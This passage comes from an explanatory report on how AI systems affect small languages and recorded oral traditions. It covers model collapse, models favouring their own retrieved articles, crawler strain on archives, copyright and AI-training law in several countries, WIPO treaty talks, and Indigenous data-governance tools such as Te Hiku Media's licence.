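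The example assumes that both languages receive the same amount of machine text. If only speakers used the tools, and used them equally often, the machine-written share might be about the same in both. Small languages are more exposed because outsiders can add text without involving any speakers, as they did in Greenlandic. But a language that no translation system covers will attract little machine translation. The danger is probably greatest just after a language gets its first, poor machine translator, when there is still little human writing online to balance its output.

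Jarvis and colleagues also cite theoretical work on how much more data a model needs when some of it is synthetic, or written by other models. In one example, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes 10,000 training examples instead of 1,000, but it takes 100,000 if a tenth of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge that this calculation may be pessimistic, but a language with 1,000 pages cannot supply ten times as many, let alone a hundred. Gathering new human text is expensive, so communities may be tempted to fill the gap with synthetic text, which could pollute their own data.

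Other researchers think fears of model collapse are exaggerated. The worst results come from experiments that discard the original human text and train each new model only on the last one's output. In practice, old human text stays available and new text is added to it. Jarvis and colleagues accept this point and also note that human learners simplify a language a little as they pass it on, which makes it more regular and easier to learn. These arguments are weaker for a small language than for English. Keeping the original 1,000 pages prevents total collapse, but a developer who cannot tell them apart from the other 10,000 will train mostly on those.

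Software that tries to detect machine-written text may not solve this. Jarvis and colleagues warn that such detectors can be unreliable or biased against uncommon uses of language, so they could throw out genuine pages, as the quality filters described earlier do.

### When a model retrieves its own writing

Model collapse takes effect when developers train a new model. A similar narrowing can happen much sooner in systems that search the web, because a page written by AI can shape the next answer as soon as the search finds it. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved pages.)

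The researchers took 1,019 questions, such as which restaurants in a city are best, and gave the model pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. The model answered each question ten times. The researchers then had it expand one of its answers into an online article, added the article to the available pages and repeated the process. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, if the question didn't ask for a list, said essentially the same thing.

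Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, new articles competed with the original pages in a search, and with one model the share of list questions that collapsed rose from 2 per cent at the start to 77 per cent at the end. In another version, replacing a single original page with the model's own article raised the share from 3 to 23 per cent. The models cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality. When the researchers added no model-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

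The simulations leave out the new pages that people keep writing, which would slow the process. The questions also aren't much like those someone would ask about an endangered tradition. Druck and Smith dropped every question with fewer than five sources, and a little-known craft may have only one or two. If a language has three human-written pages about a medicinal plant and somebody publishes one AI-written article about it, that article makes up a quarter of the material. If two villages prepare the plant differently, a system that favors its own article may keep repeating one method and drop the other. Nobody appears to have tested this in a small language.

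A detector classed 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9 per cent in January. Detectors make mistakes. The share is probably lower for plant remedies, because many of the questions were about products and brands, and companies publish a lot of AI-written material about those.

### Crawlers that overload archives

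AI companies also affect archives by copying them. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) describes how large numbers of crawlers gathering training data strain the servers of online heritage collections and sometimes make them fail. Weinberg wrote the report for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University that helps small cultural institutions open their collections.

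Of the 43 institutions the lab surveyed, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic and 27 attributed it to AI training crawlers, according to Briefly's *Bots are overwhelming websites with their hunger for AI data*. Respondents feared that the cost of keeping collections online would keep rising. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out, but the report found it ineffective.

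The survey shows that the problem is widespread among the 43 institutions that answered. It cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere, because the sample is small and institutions with trouble may have been more willing to reply. Maiberg reports in *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums* that all 43 were in Europe, North America and Oceania, so the survey does not cover archives in Africa, Asia or South America. The institutions also had to judge for themselves what the crawlers were for, which is hard to tell from server records.

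A rough calculation shows how much traffic crawlers can add to a small archive. Suppose a community puts 500 hours of recordings online as MP3 files, about 52 gigabytes, and 100 people a month each listen to ten minutes. Together they download about 1.7 gigabytes a month. One crawler that copies the whole collection uses as much data as those listeners do in two and a half years, and several crawlers may return every few weeks. PARADISEC has no core funding, so any increase in its running costs would leave less money for digitising tapes.

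An archive can defend itself by requiring visitors to log in or by blocking whole ranges of internet addresses. Both measures also turn away some human readers, including speakers' relatives who live abroad. A login requirement also keeps search engines from listing the pages, so fewer people find them.

### Checking, labelling and keeping the recordings

Whether speech recognition and machine translation do more good than harm depends largely on how people use them. Speech recognition is safer because a listener can check a transcript against the recording. A machine translation of an English article has no original in the small language, so only a fluent speaker can tell whether it is right.

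Speakers' time is therefore the limit. If a fluent volunteer needs half an hour to correct a machine-translated article and can spare five hours a week, the project can publish ten articles a week. Someone with a translation tool could produce that many in a few minutes. The Greenlandic edition had one person trying to keep up with corrections after articles were published. A project that publishes articles only after a speaker approves them will grow slowly, but it will not add to the doom loop.

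Labels are the second safeguard. An archive's metadata can record whether a person or a program made each transcript, which program it was, and whether a speaker has checked it. Developers can then train on only the human-made and checked text, without relying on a detector. Human-written text helps because, as in Le's word-prediction experiment, rare words survive much better when it makes up some of each new training text. But labels work only if people apply them honestly, and the people selling false Mohawk books had every reason not to.

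Finally, an archive can keep its recordings on its own computers. Uploading a restricted recording to a company's transcription service gives a copy to a company the speaker never approved. Meta's speech models are free to download, and the smallest can run on low-power devices. Tuning that model took an hour on 32 graphics processors, so a single one might take a day or two. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built its own speech tools. Inuit developers argue that Inuktitut language technology must stay community-owned to guard against malicious use of AI (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*).

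All three safeguards are easiest for a language that still has several fluent speakers with time to spare. If only one speaker remains, her time would be better spent on recording, and on repeating and explaining difficult passages, than on correcting drafts. Speech recognition will probably improve, but nobody will be able to check its output without her explanations.

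## Who owns a recorded tradition, and may AI developers copy it?

Communities seldom own the copyright in recordings of their traditions, and copyright usually determines whether a developer may copy a recording. Suppose that in 1975, in the United States, an elder told a visiting linguist that her grandfather knew to plant maize when a certain shrub flowered. The linguist taped the story, and the elder died in 1985. In 1995 the linguist gave the tape to a university archive, which put it online in 2010 under an open licence. In 2023 a crawler copied it for a training corpus.

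### From the telling to the crawl

Before the linguist switched on the recorder, nobody owned copyright in the story, and the elder's only protection was that she could decline to tell it. US law protects a work only once somebody has fixed it in a lasting form, such as writing or tape. Some countries, including France, also protect spoken works, but their laws still require an author, and nobody can name the author of a story that many generations have told.

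The taping created up to two copyrights. One covers the elder's own wording, if she shaped the story rather than repeating a fixed text. It lasts 70 years after her death, so her heirs hold it until the end of 2055. The other covers the sound recording. In most countries, that copyright belongs to whoever made or arranged the recording, in this case the linguist or the linguist's employer. US law is less clear and may treat the elder as a co-author of the recording, because it captures her performance. If she signed a release form, she may have given up her rights to both.

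Many countries also give performers rights over recordings of their performances. A 1996 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, covers people who perform "expressions of folklore", so it can protect a storyteller whose words are too traditional for copyright. But the right belongs to the storyteller, not her community. The treaty also requires countries to protect it for only 50 years after the recording, so the required protection for a 1975 tape ended in 2025.

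When the linguist deposited the tape, the archive received permission to keep and share it but probably did not receive the copyright. The linguist set the access conditions. The elder's heirs could have objected to the use of her words if they knew about the deposit.

In 2010 the archive, with the linguist's agreement, applied a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work if they credit the source. Nobody can take that permission back from people who already have a copy. The licence covers only the rights of the person who grants it, so it doesn't cover the elder's wording if her heirs still own the rights to it. They could ask the archive to take the recording down, and many archives would agree without arguing about the law.

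By 2023 the linguist had already allowed copying, so the linguist could complain only about the missing credit. The elder's heirs could sue the developer, but they would first have to register her telling with the US Copyright Office. The law awards fixed sums in damages only for works registered before the copying began. Without that earlier registration, the heirs would have to prove a financial loss or show what the developer had earned from this one recording, and both are close to impossible when anyone can download it free.

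The community has no copyright claim at any of these steps unless somebody transfers a right to it. *Scraped Without Asking*, by rawveg, reports that Indigenous advocates at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 complained that the institutions holding such material have no clear duty to treat tribal authority over it as more than a courtesy. A crawler does not distinguish an elder's recording from any other audio file, so the recording can be copied without bad intent.

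The law of confidence sometimes gives communities a claim that copyright does not. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara people in central Australia persuaded a court to stop a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford from being sold in the Northern Territory. They argued that he had published religious secrets men had told him in confidence decades earlier. A community could make the same argument about a ceremony on a restricted tape, but the elder told her planting story openly.

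### Where copyright and tradition part ways

Copyright gives an identifiable author rights for a limited time, and most traditions are older than that. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories in Maine on 36 wax cylinders, which rawveg describes as the oldest surviving ethnographic field recordings. Museums and the Library of Congress kept them largely out of the community's reach for more than a century, and 26 of the cylinders can still be played. Any copyright in the singers' own words almost certainly expired before their descendants could have used it.

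A long copyright can also work against a community. If the linguist who made the 1975 tape had died in 2015 without granting an open licence, the linguist's heirs would hold the copyright until 2085. The elder's great-grandchildren would need the heirs' permission to put the recording in a schoolbook.

Courts have rarely accepted a community as an author. In the best-known attempt, the 1998 Australian case *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles*, a company had imported and sold clothing fabric printed with a copy of a painting by the Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun. The judge refused to make the Ganalbingu people co-owners of the copyright, but found that the artist owed them a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that broke their law, and to act against people who copied it. If an artist failed in that duty, the clan might be able to sue. This helps when the copyright owner belongs to the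 community and accepts its law, but a visiting linguist who owns the copyright may owe no such duty. More broadly, many states do not recognise Indigenous peoples as distinct peoples with collective rights, according to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025).

Some countries have written separate laws. Ghana's Copyright Act of 2005 places the rights in folklore with the president, in trust for the people, so the state, not the storyteller's community, decides how it may be used. A Kenyan law of 2016 gives communities rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and requires their consent before others exploit them. Each law applies only within its own country.

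The largest gap concerns the content of the story, because copyright protects a particular expression but leaves facts, styles and methods free for anyone to use. A chatbot that tells a farmer to plant when the shrub flowers infringes no copyright, even if the elder's heirs have registered every word. The heirs can object only to the copying of her wording or of the recording, which happens mainly when a developer assembles the training corpus.

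### Five sets of rules on copying for training

Countries differ on whether AI developers need permission to copy a recorded tradition. Some have a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for computer analysis without the owner's permission.

| Place | Rule for AI training | Can the copyright owner refuse? | Must the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts decide case by case whether copying was "fair use" | Only by suing | Only if it loses or settles |
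| European Union | Anyone may copy material they can lawfully open, unless the owner has opted out | Yes, except to research and heritage bodies | Only if the owner opts out and then sells a licence |
| Australia | No exception | Yes | Yes, if the owner asks for payment |
| India (proposal) | Automatic licence for all lawfully accessed works | No | Yes, a share of revenue |
| Japan | Developers may copy for analysis | Rarely | Rarely |

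**The United States** has the least predictable rule. Judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California found that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another federal judge in California also ruled for the developer, though he thought such training would usually be unlawful. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both judges ruled only on the evidence before them. By February 2026 the law firm MoFo (2026) nevertheless saw agreement forming among judges that training a general-purpose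 model is "highly transformative", which favours the developer.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court held that 2,243 of these headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that training a competing product on them was not fair use. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test how far the reasoning goes (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw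 Content Fight*).

If a one-sentence summary of a legal point can have copyright, as the court ruled, then a botanist's one-sentence summary of how a village uses a plant perhaps can too. That copyright would belong to the botanist, not the village. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which a sentence gets no protection if there are only a few ways to express its idea.

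The second effect concerns competition. If a community sold a language course, owned the copyright in it, and a company trained a rival language tutor on the lessons, the community's position would resemble Thomson Reuters'. The elder's heirs would be in a much weaker position against a general chatbot, because it does not compete with her story in any market. In either case, only a copyright owner can sue.

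US courts have not settled the matter, Williams reported in November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by late August. Third Circuit rulings do not bind judges in California and New York, where many of the largest cases are.

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, at about $3,000 each. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifier such as an ISBN and timely registration with the Copyright Office. A taped story could not qualify, and neither could a dictionary that a community had printed but never registered.

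**The European Union** adopted its exception in a 2019 directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right, for example in a machine-readable notice on the website. Owners cannot opt out of copying by research organisations and heritage institutions for scientific research. A community with no copyright cannot opt out itself, but it could ask the linguist or the archive to do so. A cooperative archive may be its best protection under EU law.

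That protection weakens with age. Under the EU's general rule, rights in a sound recording that nobody has published or broadcast end 50 years after the recording. The rights in an unpublished, never-broadcast tape from 1975 therefore expired at the end of 2025, so nobody can reserve them now. The archive may still hold a separate EU right in its collection as a database, which normally lasts 15 years.

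In November 2025, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised and could reproduce. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so the ruling would seldom protect a story from a single web page. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for that summary asks large developers to list the top tenth of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. A small archive could easily fall below that cutoff, and the list would then not show whether a developer had copied it.

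**Australia's** attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider paid licensing instead. Developers therefore need permission to copy protected works in Australia to train a model. Copyright owners have the strongest position of the five here, but a community still depends on the linguist unless it can show that the linguist owed it a duty like the one Bulun Bulun owed.

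The refusal also applies only to copying in Australia. A developer whose servers are in Virginia can copy an Australian archive's website and defend itself under US law. Getty Images faced a similar limit in London when it sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs for training. It dropped that part of its claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

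**India** may require copyright owners to let AI developers train on their works in return for payment. In December 2025 a committee set up by the government department responsible for copyright proposed a compulsory licence covering any work a developer had lawfully accessed. Developers that earned money from their models would pay a share of revenue to a central body, which would distribute it among copyright owners. Nasscom, the software industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of.

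Under the Indian proposal, a community without copyright would get no money, and even a community that owned its recordings could not keep them out of training if a developer had lawful access to them. The committee would have to change its plan to give communities a share, but a central fund would make this easier because it would not need to match every payment to an author.

**Japan** has the most permissive rule. Since 2019, article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including a company, copy a work when the purpose is not to enjoy what it expresses. The government considers AI training to be usually covered by this exception, and owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner already sells for computer analysis.

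A community that owned and sold a dataset of its speech recordings might therefore be able to stop a developer from copying it without paying, but one that refused on principle to sell its recordings would find it harder to show that copying had harmed its interests. US courts also ask whether the copying harmed a market, so both systems tend to favour owners who already trade in their material.

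### India's library of remedies

Copyright doesn't cover methods, but a patent can give one company control of a method, usually for 20 years. In 1995 the US patent office granted the University of Mississippi Medical Center a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, which Indian households had done for generations. A patent requires a new invention, so India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research challenged it with published evidence, including old Sanskrit texts, and the office cancelled the patent in 1997. A similar dispute over a European patent on a fungicide made from the neem tree lasted from the mid-1990s until 2005.

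Fighting patents one at a time is slow, and examiners were unlikely to find the evidence because it was in Sanskrit, Tamil, Arabic or Persian. In 2001 India began building the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library. Specialists read classical medical texts and enter each remedy in a standard form, with modern names for the plants and diseases. Software presents the entries in English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The library now holds more than 400,000 formulations and techniques, and patent offices that have signed an access agreement can search it when examining applications.

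Indian officials say around 300 patent applications have been refused, withdrawn or narrowed because of evidence from the library. That is a useful result, although examiners might have refused some of them anyway, and the count doesn't show how many would have become valuable patents.

The library works because its sources were already public. Patent examiners can generally reject an application only by pointing to knowledge that was available to the public before the applicant filed. The texts meet this test, so India can restrict access to the library itself and still use it. If a few healers keep a remedy to themselves, they would have to make it public to use it as evidence against a patent, and then companies could use it without paying and crawlers could copy it.

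Healers deciding whether to publish a remedy have to weigh the risk that someone else will try to patent it if it stays unrecorded against the certainty that crawlers can reach it once it is on the open web. Most unrecorded remedies never attract a patent application. But if healers publish nothing, AI answers will probably go on omitting the remedy, as they omit most oral knowledge. India has also had to decide how open to be, and in 2022 its cabinet approved plans to let companies, researchers and others use its Traditional Knowledge Digital Library in stages, through paid subscriptions.

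Peru has tried to limit what Indigenous peoples lose when their knowledge becomes public. A 2002 law created a public register of Indigenous knowledge about plants and animals, which the government sends to patent offices, and a separate confidential register. The law also requires companies that use knowledge made public within the previous 20 years to pay part of their sales into a fund for Indigenous peoples. It does not cover stories or songs, and a developer training a model abroad is unlikely to pay into the fund.

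### The 2024 treaty on patents

WIPO's member states adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge on 24 May 2024. It would require patent applicants whose inventions are based on a plant, animal or microbe to disclose the country the organism came from. If an invention is based on traditional knowledge about such an organism, the applicant would have to name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge. Applicants who don't know the country or community would name another source, and those who have no information would declare that.

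The treaty's penalties are light. Countries may not cancel a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose a source, unless the applicant intended to deceive. Patent offices do not have to check whether a disclosure is true. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples welcomes the disclosure rule as a step against misappropriation but points out that the treaty does not require anyone to share benefits with communities. A later review of the treaty could add a benefit-sharing requirement.

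The treaty does not govern AI training, and AI may make the treaty's disclosure rule easier to avoid. Suppose a company's model suggests a plant compound for treating inflammation because its training data included several ethnobotany papers on one people's remedies. The company can truthfully declare that it doesn't know where the idea came from. According to WHO (2026), Margo Bagley of Emory University said at a meeting in Geneva in September 2026 that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs from traditional medicine but might make knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace.

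The treaty's rules do not apply yet, because the treaty takes effect three months after the fifteenth ratification or accession, according to IP-Watch's *Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Folklore*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* listed four by August 2026, from Malawi (December 2024), Uganda (July 2025), Albania (March 2026) and Peru (July 2026). At that pace, the fifteenth would come in 2032.

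The database lists 38 signatories, mostly in Africa and Latin America. The United States, China, Japan, India and all the EU's members have not signed, so the treaty currently has no support from the countries where companies file most patents. Chidi Oguamanam, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports in ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) that the United States opposes the treaty outright. He also reports unofficial signs that several other countries are preparing to join.

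### Talks on traditional knowledge itself

A treaty covering the elder's story would have to protect traditional knowledge and cultural expressions directly, and not only against patenting. A WIPO committee has worked on this since 2000. Its mandate for 2026 and 2027 is to finalise an agreement "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)", so the result could be a binding treaty, a set of recommendations or something in between.

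The committee met from 4 to 13 March 2026 and decided to carry forward its two drafts, one on traditional knowledge and one on cultural expressions, according to WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026). *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled* (Namboodiri, 2026) reports that none of the proposed changes to the text won consensus. Namboodiri writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries and blames the wealthy ones for the delay. But China's delegate also said the session had made no substantive progress, and warned against waiting another 25 years for a treaty.

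Delegates spent part of the March session arguing about whether to set aside days for sharing information before negotiating. The EU and a group of other wealthy countries wanted to do so, saying it helped everyone understand the issues. The African Group replied that this had taken up the first three days and broke the committee's mandate, under which such activities must not delay the negotiations. A United States proposal for a questionnaire on countries' existing laws also remained open.

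The most important disagreement was over who would hold the rights. The drafts print "Indigenous Peoples" with "Peoples" in square brackets, which mark treaty text that states have not agreed on. The word matters because a people can hold collective rights in international law, and copyright fits the elder's story badly because it does not recognize a collective owner. The 2024 treaty uses the full term without brackets. The Indigenous Caucus, which represents Indigenous delegates at the talks, said it was disappointed that the brackets remained in the drafts. WIPO's voluntary fund had enough money to pay for only two of those delegates to attend.

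Oguamanam found the same divisions at WIPO's General Assembly in July. States still disagreed about whether to write one agreement or two and whether to make the result binding. The United States and other wealthy countries opposed paying for Indigenous participation from WIPO's regular budget. The committee met again in September.

Even a strong agreement might not cover recordings that crawlers have already copied. The Marshall Islands, speaking for the Pacific states in March, listed retroactivity among the issues that still divide delegations. A treaty that applies only to copying after it takes effect would not cover the 2023 crawl of the elder's story. Earlier drafts also proposed weaker protection for knowledge that has spread widely than for knowledge a community has kept secret, and the elder's story has been on the open web since 2010.

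## Can communities set their own terms for AI use?

Even without a treaty, communities can tell others how they may use a recording. Many have written their own principles, labels and licences, and a few keep their files on computers they run themselves. Most of these tools bind only people who have agreed to them, so they do little to stop a web crawler.

### A dispute over Lakota recordings

The experience of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation lies in North and South Dakota, shows what can happen when nobody settles the terms first. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit co-founded by Wilhelm Meya, who is not Lakota, spent years recording elders and used the material to make a dictionary and school textbooks. The tribe was buying textbooks that drew on its own elders' speech. NBC News reported in 2022 that Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for the recordings of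 his grandmother and learned that the consortium had copyrighted its language materials.

The consortium's leaders defended the copyright as normal protection against misuse. Their dictionary had taken years of work, and learners far from the reservation use it. But in May 2022 the tribal council voted to banish the consortium and its leaders from the reservation.

The vote kept the consortium off the land but could not transfer a copyright. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, explains in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but have no authority beyond them. Companies also have no legal duty to pay a community for its data or give it a copy.

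A written agreement before the first recording session could have settled who kept the originals, who received copies and who had to approve a sale. An agreement signed today would also need a clause on AI training. Without one, a developer that wanted the recordings might need to deal only with the copyright holder.

### Principles and who enforces them

The CARE principles tell anyone who handles Indigenous peoples' data what they owe those peoples. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019 as a companion to FAIR, a set of principles that asks scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR data can still sit behind a login, but the FAIR principles are about making data easier to reuse and contain nothing on who should decide about that use or gain from it. CARE adds four requirements:

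- **Collective benefit:** the people the data came from should gain from its use.
- **Authority to control:** those people should decide how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** anyone working with the data should be able to show how the work supports the people.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including uses that nobody foresaw when the data was collected.

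Canada's First Nations had written a stricter set of principles, known as OCAP, two decades earlier. Chan (2026), in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center*, dates it to 1998 and explains that outsiders often studied First Nations without benefiting them. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns its information collectively, controls each stage of research, has access to data about itself wherever others hold it, and keeps physical possession of it. Possession adds the most practical power, because an organisation that owns data on somebody else's server has to ask for it and may have to sue.

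Neither set is law. University researchers in Canada have a strong reason to follow OCAP, because federal research funders require universities to follow an ethics policy that refers to it in its chapter on Indigenous peoples. An archive can write CARE into its rules for depositors. But a company that trains on web pages needs no grant or ethics approval, so no funder or ethics board checks whether it follows either set. For example, Open University's *Cultural Case Study* points out that Māori data sovereignty principles came out in 2018, four years before OpenAI released a speech model trained partly on Māori.

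### Labels and the Passamaquoddy cylinders

A Traditional Knowledge Label is a digital tag that a community writes and an archive attaches to an item in its catalogue. The community can use the label to name the people the item came from, ask users not to sell it, or explain that only women should hear it. Local Contexts, the organisation that runs the system, supplies the standard labels, and each community rewords them in its own language. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the labels as a non-legal tool that nobody can enforce in court.

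The Library of Congress used Traditional Knowledge Labels for the Passamaquoddy songs and stories that Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded on wax cylinders in Maine in 1890. The library sent the tribe cassette copies in the 1980s, but noise from the cylinders made much of the singing hard to follow. Engineers later made cleaner digital copies, and tribal members worked with the library's staff to revise the catalogue, which had described the recordings in an outsider's English. The new entries give titles in Passamaquoddy, and some include transcriptions, translations and an explanation of when people sang the songs.

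The records also carry three labels in Passamaquoddy. *Elihtasik* ("how it is done") is a request to credit the right people, *Ekehkimkewey* ("educational") marks material meant for teaching, and *Ma yut monuwasiw* means "this is not sold". Dwayne Tomah, a Passamaquoddy language teacher who worked on the transcriptions, has since sung the songs in public and taught them.

The tribe regained the authority to name and explain the recordings but did not gain ownership of them. Because the copyright has almost certainly expired, a company could ignore the labels and sell the songs without breaking copyright law. The labels influence people who want to behave well and need to know how, such as teachers, museum staff and most researchers.

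Communities can use labels to invite use as well as restrict it. Kukutai describes ten related labels for research data on plants, animals and genes, including two that communities can use to tell researchers they are open to collaboration or to commercial projects. Three Māori tribes have put such labels on a national database of plant, fungus and microbe specimens.

### Te Hiku Media's recordings

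Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has gone furthest in setting terms for AI. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand own it collectively. By 1960 only one in four Māori spoke the language, according to ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. Te Hiku began broadcasting in it in 1990. Its staff interviewed elders for a radio show and took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings, according to its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). The recordings hold local speech. Each tribe has its own accent and idioms, but textbooks often teach a single standard version, according to a feature republished by 1619 Education.

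Elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and approved a move into digital media. Te Hiku opened an online archive the next year, mainly so that tribal members, 84 per cent of whom live outside the region, could hear the recordings. In 2017, after digitising thousands of hours of audio, it began transcribing interviews with elders and found the work too slow to finish by hand.

Te Hiku won public funding in 2018 to teach computers Māori. To gather transcribed speech, it built an app that showed people a sentence and recorded them reading it aloud, and it asked Māori communities to take part. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station.

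Te Hiku used these recordings to build Kaituhi, a web tool that transcribes Māori, and a synthetic Māori voice. It has also made a pronunciation practice app and another that carries tribal radio stations from across the country. By June 2025 its transcription tool was 92 per cent accurate, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025). If that means eight words wrong in every hundred, an hour of speech at 120 words a minute would need about 576 corrections. At ten seconds each, they would take 1.6 hours, plus listening time.

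### What the Kaitiakitanga licence forbids

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its licence puts the data, and any tool made from it, under Māori custom. Any benefit must return to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not release the data openly and decides each access request separately.

Kukutai describes the version that covers Te Hiku's programming interface, which lets other companies' software send speech to Te Hiku for processing. Users must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech. Without the ban on building collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori video through the transcriber, keep the transcripts and train its own model on them without ever seeing Te Hiku's archive.

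Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it has turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He thinks Māori people should be the ones to decide whether Apple's voice assistant speaks their language. But Te Hiku has discussed sharing its technology with other Indigenous communities.

### The complaint over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, which is 0.2 per cent of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. The Māori figure may be too high. OpenAI reported in its Whisper paper that most of the supposedly Welsh audio in part of the data was English that software had mislabelled, and the same could have happened with Māori.

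Four members of Te Hiku's language technology project objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build a model from the data and release it. The programmer Simon Willison quoted these questions on his blog (Willison, 2023). OpenAI did not reply when Context asked for comment.

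In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell asked Whisper's developers to work with Māori on how others could use the data, and to retrain the model without the Māori language. The first reply pointed out that the request was on the page for an English-only version. Retraining the multilingual version would have been expensive, because nobody can simply delete a language from a finished model. The original would also have stayed in circulation, since OpenAI had published Whisper for anyone to download.

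Te Hiku's licence could not help, because OpenAI had never signed it and the audio came from the web. Some of the audio may have come from videos that speakers uploaded themselves. In its history of its work, Te Hiku warns that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to create new works from it, and argues that they also give up their rights to the data.

New Zealand law offers little more. The Crown has a duty under the Treaty of Waitangi to protect the Māori language, which the government recognises as a *taonga*, or treasure, but a company in California has no such duty. Kukutai notes that the Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights and that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty. B2B News, a New Zealand business outlet, cites a 2024 Newsroom report that the law cannot protect Te Hiku's database.

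Officials know about the gap. The Treasury wrote in July 2024 that generative AI could undermine Māori custom and lead to commercial exploitation, and in 2025 the culture ministry discussed new regulation of AI-generated cultural content. The government's AI strategy, published a month later, said only that the Māori development ministry "is exploring ways" to prevent misappropriation. Government contracts may change company behaviour sooner than a new law would. B2B News expects agencies to demand evidence from suppliers of how their AI tools treat Māori material.

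### A licence with two prices

Te Hiku decides case by case, which takes staff. The Nwulite Obodo licence (Igbo for "building up a community"), written at the University of Pretoria's Data Science Law Lab for African language data, sets the terms in advance. Ordinary open licences give a start-up in Lagos and a technology giant in California the same free access, although the giant is far better placed to profit from it. Under this licence, users in Africa and other developing countries mainly have to give credit and share what they make under the same conditions. Users in wealthy countries have to agree to give something back, in money or in another form.

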